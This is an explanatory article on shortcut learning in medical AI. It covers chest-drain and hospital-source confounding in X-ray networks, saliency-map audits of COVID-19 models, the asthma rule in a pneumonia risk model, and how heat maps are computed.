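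Those figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a hospital. CheXpert has no drain labels, so the researchers used a second network to find the drains and kept only the films with its highest-confidence predictions. The drains in the experiment were therefore probably easier to see than usual. The test set was also small, with only 100 films.

Kina and Petersen then found that they could repair much of the damage without retraining the network. If pneumothorax is present in 75% of the training films with drains and 25% of those without, the network will score a film with ambiguous lungs about 0.75 if it shows a drain and about 0.25 if it doesn't. Adjusting the scores in each group as if half of its patients had pneumothorax brings both to 0.5, so the remaining differences between scores come from the lungs. The researchers fitted a correction of this kind separately for films with and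 without drains. The AUC of 0.226 rose to 0.73, and the AUC of 0.995 fell to 0.73. The network had therefore learned real signs of the disease, but the drain's effect on the scores had obscured them. The correction only works if someone already suspects that drains affect the scores and can tell the software whether each new film shows one.

### Drains and the gap between men and women

Researchers had noticed for some years that chest X-ray networks were more accurate for one sex than the other, depending on the disease. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not remove the gap, and an earlier study had ruled out breast shadows as the cause of the gap in detecting pneumothorax.

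Olesen and colleagues traced much of the gap between the sexes to the drains. In the CheXpert films they examined, about half of both the men and the women with pneumothorax had a drain. Among patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had one. A network that treats a drain as a sign of disease will therefore give misleadingly high scores to more men than women. The gap was statistically significant when the researchers tested their networks on CheXpert's natural mix of patients, but not when they made drains equally common in men and women.

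The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the gap had disappeared completely, and the researchers note that other illnesses in the two groups could have contributed. Still, a hospital that found a gap in the tool's accuracy between the sexes and responded by collecting more films of the disadvantaged sex would not have addressed the cause.

### A commercial system that did not show the fault

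In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues found no such weakness in Annalise CXR, a commercial product. Its developer had trained it to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. Three specialist chest radiologists labeled the 2,557 test examinations, with access to the patients' other scans and reports.

The product had an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. For tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous kind in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side, the AUCs were 0.997 and 0.998. The researchers also looked at patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. They had decided that a drop in AUC of more than 0.05 would matter, and they ruled out a drop that large in every subgroup.

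Annalise.ai, the developer, paid for the study, and nine of the eleven authors were employees of the company or on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner, who had helped to discover the original fault, was one of the two authors who declared no interests. The test was internal, because its examinations came from the same population as the training data. Only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces were in patients without drains. The paper gives no separate score for patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax, in whom a model that relied on drains would raise false alarms.

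Among patients without drains, however, the product could tell who had a collapsed lung, which is good evidence on the question that matters most in this case. The older networks were much worse at this. Seah and colleagues credit the 124 labels. They point out that the largest drop, to 0.968, was in patients who were not upright, and position was the only subgroup in the study that had no label in training. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. Nobody trained the same network without the extra labels, so the product may have done well simply because it was very good at finding pneumothorax in general.

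### Newer models and unreliable drain labels

The shortcut remains a concern in newer kinds of model. Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, which learned from chest X-rays and the text of medical reports. They kept its image-reading part fixed and trained simple classifiers on top of it to detect pneumothorax in NIH films. The AUC was 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for films without.

This gap probably doesn't measure the same thing as the gap of 0.17 in the original study, so the apparent large improvement may be misleading. The MedCLIP team appear to have compared patients with drains only with other patients with drains. A drain can't help a model tell two patients apart if both have one, so that comparison would hide most of the benefit of the shortcut. The classifiers' scores also matched the actual probability of disease poorly, and tended to be overconfident in both groups.

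The drain labels are a weakness in this research. Volunteers without medical training had labeled drains in the NIH films that showed pneumothorax, but not in the far larger number that didn't, so Pedersen and colleagues used a network's labels for the rest. The network labeled 46% of the test films without pneumothorax as having a drain, which seems high compared with 15% to 23% in CheXpert. It also missed drains in three of five films that the team examined closely.

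*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes another automatic drain detector built for the same purpose. It found every drain in its own test set and classified 97.1% of the films correctly. Its training and test films came from the volunteers' collection, in which every patient had pneumothorax, so the high score is weak evidence of how well it works on people without the condition. According to the paper, the labels may also contain errors, so an audit for hidden subgroups can run into the original problem of bad labels again.

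Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire tried to find the shortcut without any drain labels in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). They used 1,152 CheXpert films in which every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did. They trained a simple classifier on the features of an existing X-ray network and measured its accuracy separately for the four combinations of drain and disease. In the worst group, it was right only 33.3% of the time. The same classifier trained on a balanced set of films reached 56.0%.

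To find the cause, the researchers used a second network to break the features into thousands of simpler patterns, and kept the 120 that best separated films with a collapsed lung from those without. An AI agent rated how likely each pattern was to be something other than evidence of a collapsed lung. It picked out patterns that it described as chest drains crossing the lung, as well as heart-monitor leads, text printed on the film and the borders of the image. When the team retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on the suspicious patterns, its accuracy in the worst group matched that of the balanced version, and exceeded it in several runs.

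As with the clustering in 2019, a search inside the network found a fault that the researchers already knew about. The perfect link they had planted between drain and disease also made the fault easier to find. Each of the four test groups had only 25 patients, so a single film changed a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Even the balanced classifier was wrong on 44% of the films in its worst group, an error rate too high for clinical use.

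## The COVID-19 models whose faults were found with explanation tools

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratory tests were scarce and slow, and researchers published many networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021). As with the pneumonia model, a comparison between hospitals gave the first sign of a fault. The researchers then used explanation tools to identify which features of the X-rays the networks relied on. Of the X-ray cases, this one gives the best evidence that such tools can help an auditor.

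The faulty models probably harmed few patients, if any. In a 2021 article from the Allen School, the authors' department at the University of Washington, DeGrave said it was safe to assume that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, and hospitals were wary of liability. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research.

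### Infected patients from one source, everyone else from another

Developers had very few chest x-rays of infected patients. According to *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, most public collections covered only 100 to 200 patients, so researchers pooled x-rays from different hospitals and countries. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), in *COVID-Net*, combined five public repositories into a set of 13,975 x-rays, of which only 358 showed COVID-19. The x-rays of people without pneumonia all came from one repository, and the COVID-19 x-rays all came from the other four.

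DeGrave and colleagues built Dataset I to imitate this approach. They built Dataset II as a fairer version, with all its X-rays from the same part of Spain.

| | Films with COVID-19 | Films without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 312, mostly copied from journal articles and websites | 112,120 from the NIH, plus 96 from the same articles and websites |
| Dataset II | 1,596 from several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia |

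The rule that predicts from the hospital alone had an AUC of about 0.86 on the mixed films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It would have an AUC of 0.9996 on Dataset I and exactly 1 on Dataset II. The Spanish films in Dataset II were more alike, but those of infected and uninfected patients still came from entirely separate sources.

The researchers call this worst-case confounding. A network can classify almost every training film correctly by using any difference between the two collections, and nothing in the data prevents this. Penalizing the network for recognizing the source would not help, because a network that could not tell the sources apart would also be unable to tell patients with COVID-19 from those without it.

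### The fall between internal and external tests

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks with the same 121-layer design as CheXNet on each dataset and tested each network on both. The table gives the average AUCs.

| Trained on | Internal test | External test (the other dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The preprint describes the first fall as a loss of half the network's performance. That is correct if performance means how far the network scored above 0.5, the score for guessing. This margin shrank from 0.49 to 0.26. The Allen School's article says that accuracy was "reduced by half", which could wrongly suggest that the network was right half as often.

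Differences in how the films were chosen and labelled could also have caused the gap. Journals tend to print clear examples of a disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included infected people whose lungs looked normal. A network trained on journal images might fail on the Spanish films without using any shortcut. To check this, the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, with an AUC of 0.973 internally and 0.74 externally. Simpler networks did not close it either.

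### Saliency maps

The team made saliency maps with a method called expected gradients. It starts from a comparison film of an uninfected patient and blends it gradually into the film under study. At each step it measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the network's output. The importance of pixel *i* is an average over many comparison films and many stages of blending:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

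Here *x* is the film under study, *x′* a comparison film, *f* the network's output and *α* the stage of blending, from 0 to 1. A pixel gets a high value if it differs from the comparison films and the network is sensitive to it.

Some of the explanation maps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope. Others highlighted the side markers, or arrows drawn on the film for publication. On one film of an infected patient, the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners, and on another, only the diaphragm was highlighted.

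The researchers also checked that the highlighted pixels affected the network's output. On 100 films, they replaced the top 10% of pixels with those of an average COVID-19 film. This changed the output significantly more than replacing the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

### Networks that turn one kind of film into the other

A saliency map shows where an important feature is but not which aspect of it matters. A bright patch over the shoulder could mean the network responds to the bone, its position or the darkness of the background. The team therefore also used generative adversarial networks, which produce altered images.

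One network learned to alter films without COVID-19 to look as if they came from the COVID-19 collection, while an opposing network learned to tell the altered films from real ones. Each improved by competing with the other. A second pair learned the reverse change. Training also required a film converted one way and then back to match the original, which discouraged changes unrelated to the difference between the collections. A person could then compare the original with the altered film to see what had changed.

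The generative networks made the lungs cloudier when adding COVID-19 to an image and clearer when removing it, so the films contained real signs of disease that a network could learn. They also frequently added or removed side markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

These changes show how the collections differ, but a diagnostic network may not use every difference. When the researchers fed the altered films back into their diagnostic networks, the networks reliably gave the opposite diagnosis, so they were using at least some of the altered features. This test could not separate the effect of cloudy lungs from that of a new marker, because both had changed at once.

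### Moving a marker from one film to another

To isolate single features, the team edited films by hand, swapping the side markers between a film of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The network's output for the uninfected patient rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log-odds, or from about a one-in-a-million estimated probability of COVID-19 to about 50%. The infected patient's probability fell only from above 99.99% to about 99%. Both shifts were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size.

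The researchers then moved the shoulders in an uninfected patient's film up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 films. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 76,000 to nearly 1%. The network would still have called the film negative, but the position of the shoulders affected its output.

The table lists the suspected shortcuts and how the team found each one.

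| Feature | Why it predicted COVID-19 in the training data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Side markers | Their style differed between collections | Saliency maps, generated films, editing |
| Arrows and other annotations | They appeared only in films copied from articles and websites | Saliency maps, generated films |
| Position of the shoulders | They were higher in the COVID-19 films | Saliency maps, editing |
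| Edges and corners of the image | Positioning, X-ray view or image processing differed | Saliency maps, generated films |
| Diaphragm and outline of the heart | Positioning and X-ray view probably differed | Saliency maps |

The evidence is strongest for the markers and shoulders, because editing them in experiments changed the output. But the published figures come from individual films, so they don't give the average size of the effect.

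The audited networks were also reconstructions. Janizek and DeGrave told Physics World that researchers often publish directions for making a model instead of the trained model, and that the same directions can produce many different networks. They audited hundreds of versions to account for this variation and found that the choice of design mattered much less than the data.

### Why a handful of films looked fine

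Janizek warned in the Allen School's article that a model may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many. Some maps did highlight the lungs, and some X-rays have no side marker to highlight. If, hypothetically, 30% of a network's maps highlighted a side marker, someone who looked at five maps would have about a one in six chance of seeing no highlighted marker, and could easily dismiss a single one as a quirk. Among 100 maps there would be about 30, which would be hard to dismiss.

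DeGrave and colleagues therefore drew 100 films at random from each dataset and counted how often the map highlighted a marker. They also averaged all the films in each of the four collections into a single image. Features that vary from patient to patient blur away in such an average, but markers that are always in the same place remain visible. Anyone can compare these averages before training a network.

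COVID-Net's developers had used an explanation method too. *COVID-Net MLSys* (2021) reports 93.3% accuracy and says the developers' analysis was meant to ensure that the model used signs of disease rather than embedded text or imaging artifacts. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen later tested a March 2021 version in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2022). Its sensitivity was 77% on X-rays from its own collection and 41% on X-rays from the Valencia region. In a test where half the patients were infected, its positive predictive value fell from 0.99 to 0.55, which is little better than chance. The version tested may have differed from the one the developers examined, but their favorable explanation analysis had not settled whether COVID-Net would work elsewhere.

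The same kind of analysis was more useful for a related model that reads CT scans, which are cross-sectional X-ray images. *COVIDNet-CT* (2020) reports that the explanation method revealed that some early versions based their decisions on the table under the patient and on imaging artifacts. The developers found this before they settled on a final model. A table is easy to recognize as irrelevant, which probably helped them notice the problem.

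### Shortcuts that also work at the next hospital

Like the chest drains, some of these shortcuts can keep working at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues argue that a model can therefore pass an external test for the wrong reasons. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that recognizes a patient's sex from the X-ray can use it to predict COVID-19 at both. The team trained networks to identify sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and their AUCs were all about 0.95 or higher on the dataset they were not trained on. A diagnostic network could therefore use either cue at a new hospital.

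Their data can be used to estimate roughly how much sex could have contributed. In Dataset I, 36% of the films from the COVID-19 source and 44% of the NIH films were of women. The corresponding figures in Dataset II were 43% and 51%. A rule that ranked every man above every woman would have an AUC of about 0.54 in both datasets, so the shortcut would transfer completely. However, it could explain only a small part of the external scores of 0.76 and 0.70.

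Patient positioning may have mattered more. The researchers found similar differences in positioning between infected and uninfected patients in both datasets, but they did not measure how much these differences contributed to the external score. Their conclusion that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19 is a reasonable estimate, since about half of the performance disappeared in the external test and shortcuts accounted for some of the rest.

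Dhont and colleagues found a harsher test that does not require explaining the network. They trained four networks on infected patients from COVID-Net's collection and uninfected patients from the Valencia region, then swapped the sources for the test. Sensitivity fell from 84% to 94% on films from the original sources to between 4% and 8% after the swap. When the team trained on the opposite combination, one network caught 80% of the infected patients after the swap but also flagged nearly all the uninfected ones. Both results are worse than guessing, because the networks were still sorting films by source.

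The exchange requires infected and uninfected patients from at least two sources. In the *Physics World* interview, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute X-rays from both groups, which would also have prevented the worst of the confounding.

### A shortcut with no location

Dhont and colleagues also made saliency maps, which often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including places where text or symbols can appear. An auditor might reasonably have concluded that the networks were using the text and that covering it would solve the problem.

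In a more drastic version of this remedy, the researchers blacked out everything except the lungs and retrained the networks on COVID-Net's collection. Positive predictive value was still 0.95 to 0.98 on films from that collection but only 0.61 to 0.63 on the Valencian films. They attribute the remaining bias to overall differences in the images, such as contrast and noise. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, also identify contrast and sharpness as shortcuts in COVID-19 films. These properties belong to the whole image, so a map has no single spot to highlight.

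This result is compatible with the marker experiment, since a network may use a marker when one is available and otherwise rely on contrast. An explanation can correctly identify one shortcut while others remain, so developers who remove the highlighted feature need to repeat the external test.

Heat maps can also be falsely reassuring. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes work by Bassi and Attux in which the heat maps highlighted the areas radiologists considered important, but the experiments still showed signs of bias from the choice of dataset.

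### The 2024 benchmark and its ambiguous maps

Better data removed the worst of the confounding, but the maps were still hard to read. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published designs, including COVID-Net's, on 20,515 examinations from a British national database. They tested the networks on held-out films from the database, on 11,204 films from Leeds and on 852 from Granada in Spain.

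| AUC | British database | Leeds | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network (Xception Net) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| COVID-Net's design | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90. The new scores were lower but held up at Leeds, which suggests that the data accounted for much of the earlier success. The fall at Granada is harder to interpret because that hospital counted a film as positive only if the patient had tested positive within 24 hours of it, while the British definition covered several weeks. At Granada, the best network missed about 94% of infected patients whose films showed mild disease and 33% of those with severe disease.

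Harkness and colleagues made saliency maps for infected patients the best network had correctly identified. One method consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. A finer-grained method also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes, implanted ports for giving drugs, and writing on the film.

Such a map could come from a network that recognizes the disease in the lungs and gives the breathing tube little weight, or from one that depends on the tube and might miss an infected patient who doesn't have one. The researchers made maps only for patients the network had correctly identified, so the maps give no direct information about the patients it missed. An auditor could find out which kind of network it is by testing it separately on patients with and without tubes, as researchers did with chest drains.

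The paper first lists the highlighted edges of the heart among the clinically relevant regions, but later treats them as evidence of a shortcut, because the heart's outline changes with the direction of the X-ray beam. Patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from behind, while those too ill to stand are X-rayed from the front. In the training data, 83% of the infected patients' X-rays and 65% of the others were taken from the front. Sicker patients are likely to be X-rayed from the front at any hospital, so an external test might not expose the shortcut.

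The error counts support the second interpretation. At Leeds, the best network raised false alarms more often on films taken from the front. Sicker patients may also have other lung diseases that resemble COVID-19, so the comparison doesn't prove that the network used the view itself. The network retrained on films cropped to the area around the lungs raised even more false alarms on films taken from the front, and its AUC at Leeds fell from 0.78 to 0.77. By counting the films of each kind in the training data, an auditor could have suspected the problem before making any map.

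## The pneumonia risk model that rated asthma as protective

Researchers found the faults in the X-ray models by comparing scores, reviewing misread films and experimenting on the networks. In an older case, the models learned from patient records, and researchers found a dangerous pattern by reading one model's list of plain rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case and proposes a type of model that makes such patterns easier to see.

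### Deciding which patients could go home

In the mid-1990s, a group from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The possible savings were large. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) put the 1994 cost of a hospital case at $7,517 and that of a home case at no more than $421.

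The group's main dataset covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of them died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) lists 46 variables for each patient, including age, blood pressure, asthma and seven findings from the chest X-ray. The group trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

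One of the eight was a program that learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5 is at low risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also learned from one of the project's datasets that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The 1995 and 1997 papers don't mention the asthma rule, so the claim depends on the later account, though Caruana was on the original team.

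### True in the records, dangerous at the hospital door

Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. In a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana added that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner. The 2015 paper gives no death rates for these patients, but the explanation is medically plausible.

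The rule was dangerous because the records and the decision concerned different situations:

$$\text{Learned from the records: } P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient},\ \text{usual hospital care})$$

$$\text{Needed for the decision: } P(\text{death} \mid \text{patient},\ \text{sent home})$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of other hospital patients die. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk would recommend sending them home, where four times as many would die.

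This model would score well on an ordinary test. The group chose its test patients at random from the same records, so the asthma patients among them had also received intensive care, and about 5% of them would have died. A model that correctly estimated their risk at home as 20% would have scored worse. Testing at another hospital would not reveal the error if doctors there also treated asthma patients aggressively.

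Cooper and colleagues recognized the general problem in 1997, writing that using their models for admissions meant assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in the hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The assumption did not hold for asthma patients. Testing it directly would have meant sending randomly chosen patients home, including some who were seriously ill, which the team considered unethical.

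### Why the group did not use the neural network

Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network was the most accurate model, but the group decided it was too risky to try on patients. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network must have done so too.

The researchers could have fixed the asthma error by, for example, retraining the network without asthma patients, but they were more concerned about patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, in which case the network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They went ahead only with models people could read, such as logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each variable. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could fix this by changing one weight.

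This decision may have reduced accuracy less than the 2015 paper suggests. That paper reports an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, which match the figures in the 2005 paper. In the 2005 study, the rule learner scored 0.851, which was not statistically significantly different from the network's 0.863. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 when trained on half as many patients, and the researchers suspected that their method of choosing variables had caused its later decline. On the larger dataset, the error rates of all eight models in the 1997 study were within one percentage point of each other.

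### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger dataset with a generalized additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results. Their version also includes some pairs of variables:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death and $\beta_0$ sets the average risk. Each $f_j$ is the curve for one variable, and each $f_{ij}$ is a colored grid showing the combined effect of two variables. The algorithm fits the single curves first, then searches for pairs that explain some of the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model has 56 curves and grids in total.

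A doctor finds the patient's value on a curve's horizontal axis and reads off the number of risk points, which can be positive or negative. Each additional point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The curve for age runs from about −0.25 below age 50 to +0.35 at 85 and above. For a patient who is average in every other respect, this moves the predicted risk from about 10% to 8% in the younger group or 14% in the older group.

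The asthma graph again showed that having asthma lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and the researchers suspect the same cause. According to them, nobody had recognized these two patterns in the 1990s, even though the group had readable models then. The rule-based models in the 1997 study contained 204 rules on average, so a doctor could easily have overlooked one, especially if it seemed less absurd than the asthma rule.

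| AUC | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The model with curves and pairs did as well as the black boxes on both tasks. However, the table omits the neural network, which Caruana and colleagues say had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data. That would put the neural network level with the new model or slightly ahead.

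The readmission model was also much harder to read because it had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers examine only the top six for each of three patients, and argue that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. But a doctor who reads only the largest terms for individual patients could miss a harmful pattern elsewhere in the model.

### Other traces of treatment and testing

Asthma looked protective in the records because treatment lowered asthma patients' death rate. The age curve may show the opposite effect. Predicted risk jumps at about age 86, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, in a way that raises their death rate. They also consider that the jump may be an artifact of the model. If the jump does come from treatment, the model has attributed the effect of worse care to old age itself.

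Treatment records can also reveal the diagnosis, as the chest drains did. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) gives the example of a model meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If its training records include antibiotics that doctors gave because they already suspected sepsis, the model can score well without giving any useful warning.

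A doctor's decision to order a test can similarly affect a model's predictions. In the pneumonia model, patients without a recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk. The researchers think doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked healthy. If a hospital later started testing everyone, the model could no longer use a missing value as a sign of lower risk.

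### What editing can and cannot repair

A doctor who finds a suspicious curve can flatten it to zero or redraw it. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't shift the overall level of predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for making such changes and uses it to give asthma patients an average risk. The paper calls this edit conservative, since asthma arguably should raise the risk.

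No one can determine the right height for the redrawn curve from these records, because they contain no asthma patients who stayed at home. The usual test can't confirm the edit either, since the original curve would score better on it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests instead adding a missing variable closely related to asthma and retraining the model, which only works if someone recorded that variable.

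Caruana warned in the 2017 talk that suspicious variables must stay in the model, which would rule out deleting asthma from the data before training. A likely reason, based on the 2015 paper, is that the curves for related variables change when researchers remove a variable and retrain. Wheezing, for example, could take over some of asthma's apparent protection, and a doctor would be less likely to notice it there.

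Lasko and colleagues object to patching the asthma term. They argue that the model was accurate for the question it was trained on, and that the mistake was using it for a different one. Caruana similarly said in 2017 that the unedited model would suit a health insurer but needed repair before a hospital used it to decide admissions.

The objection is strong because every curve in the model describes patients who received hospital care. People noticed the asthma error because intensive care had lowered those patients' death rate below the 11% average, which made the model's asthma rule look absurd. If intensive care had lowered the rate only to the average, the asthma curve would have been nearly flat and no doctor would have questioned it, yet sending those patients home would have been just as dangerous.

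Adding data on patients treated at home helps only partly. The 2005 study included such patients, and following its network's predictions would have meant sending 394 of the 686 test patients home. But doctors had admitted 132 of them, so the study could not show how those patients would have fared without hospital care.

A trial can test decisions made with a model even if no one can explain the model. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed giving the tool to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of a different pneumonia risk model, with 1,743 patients, in which access to the predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. Researchers running such a trial would still need to report results for asthma patients separately.

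### Checking the black box by changing one entry

The group could have tested the neural network for the asthma pattern without understanding its internal calculations. They would have taken each patient's record, run it through the network once with asthma marked "yes" and once with "no", and averaged the difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f(x_i,\ \text{asthma} = \text{yes}) - f(x_i,\ \text{asthma} = \text{no})\Big]$$

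Here *f* is the predicted risk and $x_i$ is everything else in patient *i*'s record. A negative average would show that the network treated asthma as protective, but none of these papers reports such a test. The 2015 paper says the network had "certainly" learned the pattern, while Caruana's 2017 slides say only that it "probably" had.

Changing only the asthma entry would create an impossible record, because one of the 46 variables is the patient's number of other diseases, which includes asthma. If asthma lowered the network's predicted risk for young people and raised it for old people, the two effects could also cancel out in the average. The researchers would therefore have to look at individual patients or subgroups as well.

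With only 46 variables, they could have repeated the test for each one and drawn its curve, without first suspecting asthma. The case therefore doesn't show that only a readable model could have exposed the fault. The readable model does have an advantage, because its 56 curves and grids are the entire calculation, whereas a neural network could also contain patterns involving three or more variables that single-variable curves would not show.

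Neither method can show a variable that nobody recorded. Pregnancy, the group's example of a possible hidden danger, was an input in the 2005 study but is not among the 46 variables in the larger dataset.

### From named variables to pixels

The asthma rule was easy to judge because "asthma" means the same thing in every record and doctors know that it makes breathing problems worse. A chest X-ray shrunk to CheXNet's input size has 50,176 pixels, and none has a fixed meaning, since the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung in another. A computer could fit a curve for each pixel's brightness, but a doctor could not tell whether any of the curves made medical sense.

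The pneumonia models avoided this problem because a person had already read the X-rays. The models received entries such as "pleural effusion: yes", which a doctor can judge as easily as an entry for asthma. An interpretable image model can divide the work in the same way, using a design called a concept bottleneck. One network converts the film into named findings, and a simple model then combines them into a diagnosis. If the second model gave a chest drain a large weight in diagnosing a collapsed lung, a doctor could see the weight and question it.

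The first network would still be a black box, and developers would still need to test it for shortcuts and hidden subgroups. It might report an effusion based on which X-ray machine took the film, and the second model would then combine that false finding with the others in a sensible way. Another design compares parts of a film with stored examples and shows the closest matches. A doctor can see which examples the model used, but may not be able to tell whether they were matched on the shape of a shadow or the contrast of the film.

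The curve-based model's accuracy is weak evidence of how well an image model would work if it passed a list of named findings to a readable part. Clinical experts had chosen the curve-based model's 46 variables from more than 250 because they expected them to matter, so they had done much of the work of finding useful information before training began. An image model has to find that information in the pixels, and its readable part can't use any sign of disease that is missing from the list.

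## Whether explanation methods reveal a planted fault

Doctors could judge the asthma rule because it explicitly included asthma, but a heat map of an X-ray shows only which areas influenced the model's prediction. Researchers auditing the COVID-19 models still identified several shortcuts with such maps, but they couldn't count how many the maps missed because nobody knows every shortcut those models used. A stricter test needs a model with a known fault, and the surest way to get one is to plant the fault during training.

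### How a computer makes a heat map

The simplest saliency map shows how sensitive the network's score is to each pixel:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here *x* is the film, $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel *i*, and *f* is the network's score for the disease. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.002, the pixel's value is 0.2. A computer finds all the values in one backward pass through the network. It uses the same calculus as in training, but computes the effect of changing the pixels instead of the network's settings.

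A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, so it can overlook something the network depends on. Suppose a network adds the strength of a hospital marker, *m*, to the strength of a shadow in the lung, *s*, and never gives a score above 1:

$$f = \min(1,\ m + s)$$

On a film where the marker *m* and the shadow *s* both equal 1, slightly fading either one leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero and the map is blank, although the score comes entirely from these two cues. Expected gradients, the method used in the COVID-19 audit, avoids this by averaging gradients along a path from a comparison film. If the comparison film has neither cue, the method attributes half the score to each.

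Grad-CAM, another common method, works with larger areas. The last image-processing layer of a network holds a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the film. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted grids, and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}} \qquad M_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

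*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) describes saliency maps of 14 by 14 squares, which the computer stretches over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide. Each square then covers roughly 143 by 143 pixels, which is too coarse to trace a thin tube.

Like the maps in the COVID-19 audit, both kinds show which parts of the image influenced the network but not what it inferred from them. They also cannot highlight something whose absence influenced the network. If a network labels an untreated collapsed lung as healthy because there is no chest drain, there are no drain pixels to highlight.

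### Heat maps beside radiologists' outlines

Saporta and colleagues tested whether heat maps mark the same place that a radiologist would. They applied seven methods to networks trained on CheXpert films, for ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference answer, and a separate group outlined it again to show how closely experts agree. The researchers kept the brightest part of each heat map as its outline and measured the overlap with the reference:

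$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside at least one outline}}$$

They also counted a hit whenever the brightest point of the map fell inside the reference outline.

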